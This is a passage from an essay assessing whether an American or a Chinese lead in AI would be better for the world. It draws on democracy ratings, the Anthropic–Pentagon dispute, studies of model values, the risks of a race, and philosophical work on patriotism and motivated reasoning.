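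*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the V-Dem scores for 2025. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives its totals for the same year, and its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the breakdown.

| Rating for 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0.57 (51st of 179) | 0.04 (171st of 179) |
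| Freedom House, total | 81 out of 100 | 9 out of 100 |
| Freedom House, political rights | 32 out of 40 | −2 out of 40 |
| Freedom House, civil liberties | 49 out of 60 | 11 out of 60 |

(A political-rights score can fall below zero because Freedom House deducts points from a government that deliberately changes a region's ethnic makeup to destroy a culture or tip the political balance.)

The Chinese scores reflect very serious abuses. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) describes crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, where the authorities still unjustly imprison several hundred thousand Uyghurs and no one has been held accountable. AI already contributes to these abuses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress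 people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone.

The main evidence on the other side is how fast the American scores are falling. On V-Dem's index the United States dropped from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year. V-Dem calls this by far the largest one-year American drop since 1789, and about three times the size of the next-largest drop in any country that year. The likely range for the new score is 0.51 to 0.62, all of which is well below the previous year's score and well above China's. Freedom House records a much smaller decline, from 84 to 81, though that is still the lowest American score since it began using the 100-point scale in 2002. It still rates the country "Free", while Nord and colleagues say the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

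The American decline on V-Dem's index came mainly from weaker limits on the executive, weaker rule of law and less freedom of expression. These protections matter most if the worry about AI is that a government could use it without anyone to stop it. Nord and colleagues report that the measure of how far Congress constrains the president lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest point in over 100 years. Scores for elections hardly changed, partly because V-Dem scores many features of elections only in election years.

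An AI lead would matter in the years after a country won it, so a rating for 2025 is only a guide. Three more drops of 0.18, the size of the last one, would bring the United States roughly to China's level, though there is no particular reason to expect them. According to a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, people often read too much into current trends. But a country whose rating can fall that far in a year doesn't have permanently good institutions, and anyone who wants it to have a lasting lead is relying on a prediction about its future government.

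The official might also notice that Brazil scores 0.70 on V-Dem's index and ranks 28th, well ahead of the United States, while Kenya scores 0.45 and ranks 74th. By this standard a Brazilian lead would be better than an American one, and a Danish lead better still. Neither is likely, so the senator can fairly say that the choice is between the countries that could lead, but not that the United States has the highest rating.

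A Chinese diplomat would probably object, fairly, that both indices measure political freedom and leave out how well a government reduces poverty or builds railways, which Kenyans may care about a lot. But the gap in political freedom is so wide that I know of no serious measure that would reverse it, and this premise is the best supported of the senator's five.

### Do those institutions control the AI?

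Courts and elections protect people from misuse of AI only if they can restrain whoever is using it. In the United States, private companies build the most capable models, while the president commands the soldiers and spies who may want to use them. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed what can happen when a company and the government disagree.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first company to put models of Claude's class on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the government can buy information about ordinary Americans from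 data brokers and have AI combine it into a profile of each person without a warrant. Tom's Hardware also reports that he thinks AI is not ready to run fully autonomous weapons because it can't make judgments as humans do.

On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. A few days later Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to stop using Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defence work.

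Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one law. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that she found the government seemed to want to retaliate against a critic and had little evidence that the company might sabotage its own model. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority held that by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, Anthropic had "manipulated" the product in the sense the law covers. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions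 but thought those intentions didn't matter. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The senator can point to an American company that refused its own military, sued it and won in one court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. According to Anthropic's paper, the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

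However, the company lost its defence work by refusing, and a supplier with fewer objections could replace it. The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument that an elected government, rather than a company's executives, should decide how its army uses a tool, within the law. Anthropic says in its paper that responsibility for advanced AI "should rest with democratically elected governments". This makes the superiority claim harder to defend. If companies can veto military uses, the protection depends on the consciences of a few unelected executives. If they can't, it depends on the limits on presidential power, the part of American democracy that V-Dem found had weakened most.

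The official in Nairobi might notice that Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers only mass surveillance of Americans. Even if the company had gotten everything it asked for, that limit would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to watch Kenyans.

#### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

People sometimes assume that a country's institutions directly shape its AI, so that American models will spread American values and Chinese models Chinese ones. The Chinese government does require Chinese language models to embody "socialist core values". *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models' survey answers supported this assumption.

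The researchers gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One asks respondents to rate how well each of 36 statements about moral matters, such as care, loyalty and purity, describes them. The other, part of the World Values Survey, has 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable. Each model answered every question 20 times under each set of conditions, in English and in Chinese. In some runs the researchers told the model it was American or Chinese, and in others they gave it no nationality. They then compared each model's average answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the moral questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans on the World Values Survey.

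The measure of likeness was *cosine similarity*, which here works much like a correlation. It is 1 if a model and a person rate the same items relatively high and the same items relatively low, about 0 if their ratings are unrelated, and negative if their ratings tend to be opposite.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity to an American was about 0.30 higher than to a Chinese person. This gap was only slightly smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and a model's country of origin had no detectable effect on it in the main comparison. Prompting a model in Chinese or telling it that it was Chinese moved its answers a little towards those of Chinese people, but far too little to close the gap.

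Much of the difference on the moral questionnaire came from questions about care, which Americans and the models rated far higher than Chinese participants did. On the World Values Survey, the models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues suspect that English-language training data and standard methods for making models "harmless" together produced this pattern, but they can only speculate because companies keep their training data secret.

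This result weakens the simple argument that whoever leads will spread its own values through its models. It is less informative about who controls the AI. The researchers left out survey questions about political systems, where one would most expect Party control to show, because Chinese answers were missing. Five of the 20 models also refused some of the World Values Survey questions, so the main analysis of that survey covers only 15, and all of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. A model's survey answers also may not tell us much about its uses, since a model whose answers oppose corporal punishment can still be used to match faces for the police.

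### Would the leader treat foreigners well?

The Kenyan official can't vote in American elections or join the Chinese Communist Party, so whatever makes either government behave well at home may do little to make it treat her well.

An *authoritarian* state mistreats its own people, while an *aggressive* state threatens other countries. People often confuse the two, but a state can be one without the other. Amodei himself has written that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. A critic can therefore ask why that repression should make Americans or Kenyans afraid for themselves.

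This is a good objection to the argument from self-defence. It is weaker against the superiority claim, where the interests of Chinese people count too. If an American lead would spare them some repression, that is a strong reason to favour it. But it may not, since the surveillance system in Xinjiang didn't depend on China having the world's best AI. Anthropic argues that frontier models will make such systems cheaper and more pervasive, which seems likely, but in the scenario it considers favourable, China gets comparable models a year or two later. The senator would have to explain how an American lead would help people in Xinjiang after that.

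Another reply is that repression in one country also harms people in others. Anthropic says China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that the Chinese government threatens the international human rights system and that few foreign governments have been willing to push back. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) on Freedom House's latest findings describes autocratic states working together in an increasingly organised way to undermine democracy around the world. If a Kenyan government wanted to silence its critics, a Chinese lead might well give it better and cheaper tools for doing so.

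That is a real reason for Kenyans to worry, but to support her claim, the senator would have to show that American companies and agencies would refuse to sell such tools to friendly governments, or at least would sell fewer of them. The United States has also made supporting freedom abroad less of a priority. Democracy Without Borders quotes Freedom House's finding that the United States and European Union members have "pivoted significantly away" from aid programmes that promote political rights and civil liberties.

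Democracies also haven't been reliably kind to people who can't vote in their elections. Britain and France had elected parliaments while they ruled large empires. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines don't happen in working democracies, because a government that faces voters and a free press has strong incentives to prevent them. In 1943, a famine killed millions in Bengal while Britain, a democracy, ruled it. The people who starved couldn't vote in British elections, so they lacked the protection Sen described.

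The United States never had an empire on that scale, but it helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954, and it invaded Iraq in 2003. Political scientists have long observed that established democracies almost never fight wars with one another. That should reassure people in Denmark more than people in a country that Washington doesn't consider democratic. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but for most of that time it was much weaker than the United States and had fewer opportunities to fight one, so its record doesn't show that it is the more peaceful of the two.

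The most useful evidence would be how each state behaves when it has a large advantage over everyone else. The closest case is probably 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It used two of them on Japanese cities in August 1945, but it didn't use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or anyone else. That is some evidence of restraint, and China has no comparable record to judge. But it is only one case, and the United States has a different government now than it did in the 1940s.

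Good institutions at home probably do help foreigners somewhat. Journalists can expose what an army does abroad, and some voters care. But the senator can't assume that the gap between 0.57 and 0.04 also holds for the treatment of Kenyans.

### Better than what?

The invented senator compared an American lead only with a Chinese one, and Anthropic's paper is similarly limited. It compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and spread quickly around the world. Neither scenario includes an agreement between the two countries to limit what they build, or a lead shared among many democracies. The paper often refers to a lead for "democracies", but in the favourable scenario all the leading AI companies are in the United States.

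Rendall and colleagues instead want the United States to work on AI safety, both on its own and with others. They don't think China is yet bent on racing to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States doesn't need China's consent to require careful testing from American companies, so at least that alternative is available, whatever the prospects for a treaty.

A treaty would be harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities, unlike missiles, are difficult for inspectors to count or even measure well, but they think advanced AI might itself help monitor agreements.

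Anthropic's answer to those who prefer cooperation is that it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best if the United States has a large lead, because the United States can then influence what China does. A country that is far behind may have more reason to accept limits on both sides, but it may also see such limits as a way to keep it behind. I don't think anyone has good evidence about which reaction is more likely from China.

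The invented welfare figures used earlier can show how much depends on this. The world totals were 32.02 for a US lead, 42.75 for shared development and 31.65 for a Chinese lead. Suppose Washington can either have a US lead for certain or try for shared development, and that if the attempt fails, China takes the lead. The attempt is better for the world if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

42.75*p* + 31.65(1 − *p*) > 32.02

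which means that *p* must be greater than about 3 percent. So on those figures even a very unlikely agreement would be worth trying for.

But that is because the figures make a Chinese lead almost as good as an American one. If each person in third countries gains only 1 from a Chinese lead instead of 3, the total for a Chinese lead falls to 18.75 and the attempt needs about a 55 percent chance of success. People who fear Chinese domination and people who want an agreement often disagree about both how bad a Chinese lead would be and how likely an agreement is, so it would help if they stated their estimate of each.

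### Would pursuing the lead destroy the advantage?

Even if a lead would be good to have, pursuing it may be too dangerous to be worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues describe three ways a race could go wrong.

The first is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win a race, and racing could bring about the Chinese lead that the senator fears.

A race could also start a war. Some analysts worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, but even a mistaken fear of a first strike might make a government quicker to shoot in a crisis. A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent might also hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

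The remaining danger is that people lose control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In that case it would hardly matter which country had built the systems or how it scored on V-Dem's index. Rendall and colleagues think that trying to build such systems first encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

A small extra risk can outweigh a small advantage. On the same invented figures, the US lead is better than the Chinese lead by only 0.37. If racing to secure the US lead added a 1.2 percent chance of losing control, and we count that outcome as no gain for anybody, the advantage would be gone. Counting it as no gain is generous, since Rendall and colleagues think losing control could threaten human survival.

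#### The case that American labs are safer

Anthropic agrees that a close race is bad for safety, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if Chinese companies are right behind, companies in both countries will rush their models out and governments will be afraid to regulate. A large American lead, in its view, would give the safer side time to be careful.

Anthropic cites two findings to show that the American side is safer. In the first, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. In the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models with a common *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8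 percent for American reference models.

That second gap is very large, and it would be surprising if it came from chance alone. Anthropic adds that an independent assessment published in April 2026 found a similar weakness in a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Chinese companies also often release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so that users can strip out whatever safeguards there were. (American companies have released such models too, as Meta did with Llama.)

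There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter restrictions on them, and the 94 and 8 percent come from an agency of one of the two governments. Those percentages cover only one jailbreak and one DeepSeek model from May 2025. The count of 3 in 13 has no American count to compare it with, and a lab can run tests without publishing them. It would be useful for someone in neither country to run the same tests on current models from both.

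The figures also measure protection against *misuse*. A model's refusal to help a terrorist is little evidence of whether its makers could control a much more capable successor. The danger of losing control depends largely on what a leading country would do with its extra time. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead keeps growing. That could happen because China can't get chips, even while American labs take things slowly. But if the lead is growing because American labs are going as fast as they can, nobody is using the extra time for safety.

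How a country pursues its lead therefore matters. Denying chips to China may widen the gap without speeding up American companies, although it might also frighten Beijing into racing harder. The invented senator wanted to build as fast as possible with nobody slowing her down, and Anthropic's argument about breathing room supports that approach least.

### How the doubts multiply

Someone can find each of the five premises fairly plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Suppose a sympathetic listener gives the following invented probabilities, each assuming that the premises above it are true.

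| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| American institutions are better and will stay better | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| They control how people use the AI | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| They also lead the United States to treat foreigners well | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| A US lead beats every available alternative | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Pursuing it doesn't destroy the advantage | 0.7 | 0.15 |

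The listener thinks each premise is at least as likely to be true as false, but the chance that all of them are true is only about 15 percent. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the premises would need an average probability of about 87 percent.

It is easy to do this sum wrongly, because the premises are not independent. Whether Congress and the courts can still restrain the president, for example, affects both how good American institutions are and whether they control the AI. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that these restraints survive. If they do, each of the two premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, and if they don't, each has only a 20 percent chance. Taken separately, each premise then has a probability of 0.69, and multiplying 0.69 by 0.69 gives 0.48. But the true chance that both hold is

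0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.58

Premises that depend on the same thing tend to be true or false together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes the argument look weaker than it is. The table avoids this by using the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, but a listener has to remember to raise the later numbers accordingly.

Sometimes strengthening one premise weakens another instead. If the White House took over the AI companies in order to win, the government would have firmer control of the AI, but fewer people outside the government could refuse its demands. A larger lead would let a well-behaved leader do more, but it would also give rivals more reason to stop the leader from gaining it.

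The senator may fairly ask whether all five premises are needed, since a critic can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough of them. An American lead could be better than a Chinese one even if America treated foreigners no better than China did, say because its labs were more careful. Several of the premises are also matters of degree, and the United States could control its AI imperfectly and still use it better than China would. The 15 percent is the chance that this argument works, which may be lower than the chance that its conclusion is true.

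A low probability for the American claim doesn't make the Chinese claim likely, because both can be false. Given the ratings above, the first premise of the Chinese claim is already doubtful.

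## Why loyal citizens come to believe their country is better

Tolstoy thought patriotism was stupid because every patriot believes his own country is the best, and only one of them can be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a patriot can think well of her country without thinking it better than all others. But people who make the superiority claim do think their country is better than at least its rival, and few of them reach that view by working through anything like the five premises above. Simon Keller suggests how loyalty could lead them to it instead.

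### Keller's argument

In *Against patriotism*, a chapter of his 2007 book *The Limits of Loyalty*, Keller describes how supporting Geelong, an Australian football club, affects his beliefs. When an umpire makes a doubtful decision against Geelong, Keller will probably believe it is wrong, even though he is in the stands and the umpire is much closer. If a fight breaks out, he is unlikely to blame a Geelong player. He holds these beliefs sincerely. Keller thinks loyalty to a country affects beliefs in a similar way, but does more damage.

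Keller (2005), in *Patriotism as bad faith*, gave the full argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A patriot has to believe that her country has certain fine qualities.
2. Her loyalty doesn't depend on the country's having those qualities.
3. So she has a motive to keep believing in them, whatever the evidence.
4. She can't admit this motive to herself and remain a patriot, so she hides it from herself.

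Keller thinks countries differ from families at the first step. A man can love his father while thinking him lazy and rather dull, but Keller doubts that anyone can be a patriot while thinking her country worthless. *Patriotism Without Bad Faith* (Callan 2011) describes Keller's example, the Afrikaner journalist Rian Malan, who wrote a memoir about South Africa under apartheid. Malan cared about South Africa as he cared about no other country, and may even have loved it, but he thought its national project was rotten. Keller says it would be odd to call him a South African patriot. The good qualities a patriot sees in her country also have to be important ones. *The Fragility of Patriotism* (Costa 2011) lists as examples a certain kind of history, or the values and principles that the country stands for.

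For the second step, suppose an American says she is loyal to the United States because it is free, and then learns that Canada is freer. She doesn't become a Canadian patriot. She was loyal to the United States because it was her country, and she also admired its freedom.

Together, these two facts put pressure on her beliefs. If she stopped believing that her country was free, she would have to give up her loyalty or find another way to justify it, and she wants to do neither. So she treats evidence about American freedom differently from evidence about Canadian freedom. But she can't say to herself, "I am loyal because my country is free, and I believe it is free because I am loyal", since neither half would then support the other. She has to think she has simply looked at the facts. This is what Keller means by *bad faith*, a term Jean-Paul Sartre used for hiding unpleasant truths from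 oneself or treating pleasant falsehoods as true.

If Keller is right, patriotic people should be especially resistant to evidence that makes their own country look bad, which psychologists can test in experiments. Callan begins with an example from the Second World War, the writer Fussell's list of what young American infantrymen typically believed. The list included the beliefs that America led the world in technology and had better tanks than the Germans. German tanks seriously outgunned American ones, but only the brightest soldiers noticed, and they then had to explain it away. If that is typical, intelligence doesn't protect patriots from bad faith and may make them better at it.

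A patriot can also accept a damaging fact and still deny that it matters. In Sardoč and Keller's *The trouble with patriotism*, a 2023 interview, Keller suggests that patriots who know about their country's crimes tell themselves that the country's good outweighs the crimes, that circumstances justified them, or that they don't represent the country's true nature. The invented senator could accept every fact about the invasion of Iraq and call it a departure from what America really is, while treating the camps in Xinjiang as proof of what China really is. A Chinese official could do the reverse. Each would have the facts right but judge the two countries by different standards.

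### Which premise do the critics deny?

One reply is that a patriot doesn't have to believe anything flattering about her country. She can say, "This is my country and my home, and I need no further reason." In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes J. G. Zimmermann's remark that love of one's country is often no more than an ass's love for its stall. But it accepts that such a person is a patriot, if not an admirable one, and says that Keller may have conceded this in later work.

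Callan also denies the first premise, but he has a more attractive patriot in mind. He thinks Keller conflates two meanings of "country", the state and a community of people that lives mostly in one place and extends into the past and future. Malan thought the apartheid state was rotten, but he loved and admired many of his compatriots.

Callan's main example is Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student whom the authorities imprisoned and tortured for taking part in dissident politics. In her cell she told herself that if she survived she would "still have Iran". She loved an ideal of a tolerant and humane Iran, which she took partly from medieval Persian poets and partly from the Spanish writer Federico García Lorca. According to Callan, her love is justified by the worth of the Iranian people's lives and the hope that they can build just institutions. She would therefore not need to deceive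 herself if the Persian poets turned out to be less humane than she had thought.

Costa doubts this because many unjust governments have the active support of much of their population, so a patriot can't always blame the state and treat the people as innocent. Costa adds that hope can also be a form of bad faith, if someone keeps hoping for justice because she can't bear to see how unlikely it is. These worries are fair, but they don't show that Ghahramani was deceiving herself, and Callan's argument requires only that some patriots don't deceive themselves.

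However, Callan's reply is little help to someone who claims that her country should lead the world, because it works by removing the belief that the country is unusually good. Callan's patriot assumes that Iranians are as able to create just institutions as anyone else, which is close to the opposite of a superiority claim. The person who says only "this is my home" makes no such claim either. Both have reasons to want their own people to benefit from AI, but those reasons support partiality rather than a claim that their country is better.

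Keller's other premise is that loyalty doesn't depend on the country's qualities. Costa thinks that for some patriots it does, and her evidence is a story Callan tells about the American poet Anthony Hecht, an infantryman in the Second World War. One morning a few German women came towards Hecht's company, leading small children by the hand and waving white flags, and two of the company's machine guns killed them all. For the rest of the day the soldiers made excuses, saying the women might have had bombs or radios to direct artillery. Hecht wrote that the morning left him "without the least vestige of patriotism".

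Hecht had been willing to die for his country, so it is hard to deny that he was once a real patriot. Yet when he saw strong evidence against his picture of his compatriots, he changed the picture and lost his patriotism with it. Keller could answer that Hecht was disposed to deceive himself all along, and that the horror of that morning overwhelmed this disposition. Costa objects that if Keller can say this about everyone who faces the facts, no evidence could count against him. That seems right, and it makes Hecht a good counterexample to the claim that *every* patriot is in bad faith. (Other critics of Keller's claim of necessity include Horton (2007), who debated it with him in *Patriotism and Bad Faith*.) But the soldiers who spent the day making excuses were patriots too, and Keller's argument fits them very well.

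Costa also points out that bad faith is hard to identify, because a reasonable person doesn't drop a well-supported belief as soon as she meets evidence against it. She usually looks for a way to fit the new fact in, as scientists do with a surprising measurement. Costa would call it bad faith only when someone keeps doing this with compelling evidence, so that almost nothing could change her mind. This standard is useful for judging arguments about AI leadership. A senator who explains away one bad V-Dem score for her country may have good reasons, such as doubts about how experts score courts. If she also explains away the next three, and the findings of other organisations, it begins to seem that she is doing so out of loyalty.

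Galston accepts that Keller has identified a dangerous tendency, one he suspects most people can feel in themselves. But he denies that having a motive means giving in to it. Nobody accused Ronald Reagan of lacking patriotism, yet he formally apologised to Japanese Americans for their internment during the Second World War. Senator Carl Schurz, attacked by a colleague for criticising his adopted country, said he wanted it, "if wrong, to be set right". Some non-Jewish German patriots left Germany in the 1930s because they could not stand what Hitler was doing.

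These examples show that patriots can admit terrible things about their country, but they are weaker evidence that patriots judge it fairly. Reagan apologised in 1988, more than forty years after the internment, when the wrong was much easier for Americans to admit. An apology can also become a new reason for pride, since a citizen may conclude that her country is one that admits its mistakes. She may be right, but she would need to check how often other countries apologise before counting this in her country's favour. Keller's argument applies even to dissidents. Someone who criticises the government by appealing to the nation's founding ideals still needs the nation to have had those ideals, and so has a motive to believe that it did.

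Another defence of patriotism is that it is useful, whatever it does to people's beliefs. Galston argues that decent political communities need devoted citizens to survive, and in an earlier essay he points out that Keller himself accepted that patriotism might have this kind of value. Archard (2015), in a review of *The Ethics of Patriotism*, reports that Keller later went further and said it might be a "necessary vice", because good citizenship needs some fellow feeling. But usefulness doesn't make a belief true. If believing in America's special goodness encourages Americans to pay their taxes and serve in the army, that benefits Americans, but it gives a Kenyan no evidence about how an American lead would affect her.

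Keller's argument probably doesn't apply to all patriots, but it describes a common tendency, which Callan, Costa and Galston all acknowledge. Individual honesty may not be enough to correct this tendency, because citizens may never hear unflattering evidence about their country. *Just patriotism?* (2011), which defends a conditional patriotism, recommends stronger protection for dissent, schools that teach more about the nation's failings, and a larger role for international institutions that can check national self-preference.

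### How governments do the same thing

Keller writes about the psychology of individuals, but three earlier writers on international politics described something similar among the people who govern and speak for states.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), called hypocrisy perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of a nation. He thought that governments needed it. A nation asks for its citizens' devotion on the grounds that it is their own special community and that it stands for universal values. These match the partiality claim and the superiority claim, and a government that makes both can ask for more than if it made only one. A young man may defend his town out of love of home, but he may need to hear about freedom or civilisation before he will fight on the other side of the world. Galston observes that many Americans and Europeans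 are prouder of their countries because those countries defend universal principles. Niebuhr would have agreed, but he would have worried that this pride makes it harder to notice when a country is using the principles for its own gain. One of his examples was the Spanish-American War of 1898, which Americans fought in the name of Cuban freedom, and after which the United States ruled the Philippines.

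In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr argued that dominant groups tend to identify their own interest with that of the whole community, and that dominant nations do the same with the world. His best example is free trade. Nineteenth-century Britain had the most advanced industry, so it could undersell other countries wherever they let its goods in. British writers said free trade was good for everyone. The German economist Friedrich List answered that it suited a country that was already ahead, while Germany and the United States needed tariffs to build up their own industries.

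British free traders weren't necessarily cynical, and many economists today would say they were largely right. But they had little occasion to test their belief, because the principle required so little sacrifice from Britain. Carr made the same point about peace, which the strongest powers naturally value because it preserves an arrangement that suits them. In AI, a country with the best models will easily believe that the world gains when everybody uses them, and a country that is behind will easily believe that fairness requires the leader to share. Either could be right, but neither has had to choose between its principle and its interest. AI companies also have commercial interests in these beliefs.

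Hans Morgenthau, who taught international relations in Chicago, warned against equating one nation's aims with the moral laws that govern the world. The warning is one of six principles of political realism that he added to his textbook *Politics Among Nations* in 1954. He accepted that nations are subject to moral law, but denied that any of them could be certain its own cause was what that law required. He thought such certainty was arrogant and also dangerous, because people who believe they are fighting for all that is good find it hard to compromise or to know when to stop.

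His remedy was to think of all nations, including one's own, as pursuing their interests. American and Chinese officials would then describe their aims as partiality, which each could understand in the other, and this might well make an agreement between them easier. But the remedy assumes too quickly that neither country's lead would really be better for everyone. The ratings and abuses described earlier are facts about the two countries that don't depend on what their officials want.

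### The civilising mission

In July 1885 Jules Ferry, a recent prime minister of France, defended colonial expansion in the French parliament. He argued that French factories needed export markets, that the navy needed ports where its ships could take on coal, and that France would sink in rank if it stood aside while other powers expanded. He also said that "superior races" had a right over "inferior races" because they had a duty to civilise them.

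The first reasons are partial to France, while the last is supposed to be good for the people France would rule, so the speech has the same structure as the invented senator's. Georges Clemenceau, a future prime minister, replied that he had been wary of talk about superior races ever since German scholars claimed to prove scientifically that France was bound to lose the war of 1870 because the French were an inferior race.

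The historian Alice Conklin argues in *A Mission to Civilize* (1997) that the officials who governed French West Africa between 1895 and 1930 took the civilising mission seriously. They believed that the principles of the French Republic were good for people everywhere, which makes the mission harder to dismiss than if it had been only a cover for greed. In 1905 France banned the slave trade in the colony, and over the following years hundreds of thousands of enslaved people left their masters.

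The same officials forced Africans to work on roads and railways, and some said this would teach Africans the habit of work. Under a set of rules called the *indigénat*, administrators could punish most Africans without trial, which they could not do to French citizens. France did not abolish forced labour in its colonies until 1946.

An official who sincerely believed in liberty could go on believing that France was bringing it, because he saw the coercion as temporary. The people who might have corrected him mostly had no vote in French elections, and he had already decided that they were not yet ready to judge. He may well have been right that liberty is good for everyone, but he was wrong that French rule was the way to give it to them. The two beliefs are easy to confuse, since a person who doubts the second can seem to doubt the first. A Kenyan official, whose own country was under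 British rule until 1963, may have this in mind when an American or a Chinese visitor explains that his country's lead in AI would be good for her. She can doubt him without thinking he is lying, since Ferry's successors were often sincere too.

### A suspect origin doesn't make a belief false

A Geelong supporter who says the umpire made a mistake is sometimes right, even though he would have said the same about a correct decision. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from the *genetic fallacy*. But a biased origin does make a person's confidence in a belief weaker evidence that it is true.

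Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose that a listener begins by thinking there is an even chance that an American lead would be better for the world than a Chinese one. A loyal American would say that it would be better with probability 0.95 if that is true, and with probability 0.90 if it is false. Once she has said it, the listener should think the chance that it is true is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

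which is almost where he started. Her statement has told him very little, so he needs other evidence. But it hasn't given him a reason to go *below* 0.5. That would make sense only if loyal Americans were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true.

The same numbers make her much more informative if she says the opposite. A loyal American would deny that an American lead is better with probability 0.05 if it is better and 0.10 if it isn't, so her denial lowers the chance to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or about 0.33. What people say against the direction of their loyalty deserves more attention than what they say in line with it. Any loyalty that Freedom House's staff in Washington feel, for example, should have made them reluctant to lower the American score. (Loyalty to a country isn't the only motive, though. Americans who dislike their current government have a reason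 to mark it down.)

A speaker's loyalty to her country doesn't weaken evidence that is independent of her judgment. If the senator points to prisons in Xinjiang, they exist whether or not she loves America, though her loyalty may affect which prisons she mentions.

Carr saw that if interests shape everyone's political ideas, they shape the realist's too. He also thought that nobody could live by realism alone, because it leaves no ground for moral judgment or action. A Chinese diplomat may be right that the senator believes in American leadership because she is American, but he still has to answer what she says about Xinjiang, and she can ask him where his own belief in China came from.

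## What experiments show about judging one's own country

If Keller is right about bad faith, patriots judge their own country more leniently than its rivals without noticing. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1960s. They call the general habit *motivated reasoning*: reaching a belief partly because one wants to hold it, by searching for or weighing evidence unevenly.

### Why people look for impartial reasons

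Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed many experiments and concluded that people who want to believe something try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the belief only if they can find enough evidence for it. Their wish affects which memories, beliefs and rules of reasoning come to mind. For example, a student who wants to believe he will do well at university may recall more of his past successes than his failures. He thinks he has simply looked at his record, and doesn't realise that he might have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion if he had wanted to believe that instead.

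Several kinds of experiment support this account. Participants listed more memories that fitted how they currently wanted to see themselves, and recalled them faster. They were also more willing to use a sound statistical rule when it led to the conclusion they wanted. Kunda admits that the evidence for a biased search of memory is limited. There is better evidence that wishes don't fully determine beliefs, since strong arguments often persuade people of things they would rather not believe.

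Her account helps explain why partial people find impartial reasons so attractive. "It's my country" would not persuade a dispassionate observer that the world needs an American lead in AI. A senator who wants to believe in that need must find other reasons, and she can cite American courts, a free press and the prisons in Xinjiang. A Chinese official can cite railways, falling poverty and the invasion of Iraq. Because these are all facts, neither of them feels that they are making an exception for their own side.

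The account also suggests that bias will be greatest on questions the evidence doesn't settle. Anyone would struggle to build a good case that China has a freer press than the United States. But people can only predict how either country would behave with a lasting AI lead, and a clever person can justify almost any prediction.

### The same act by two countries

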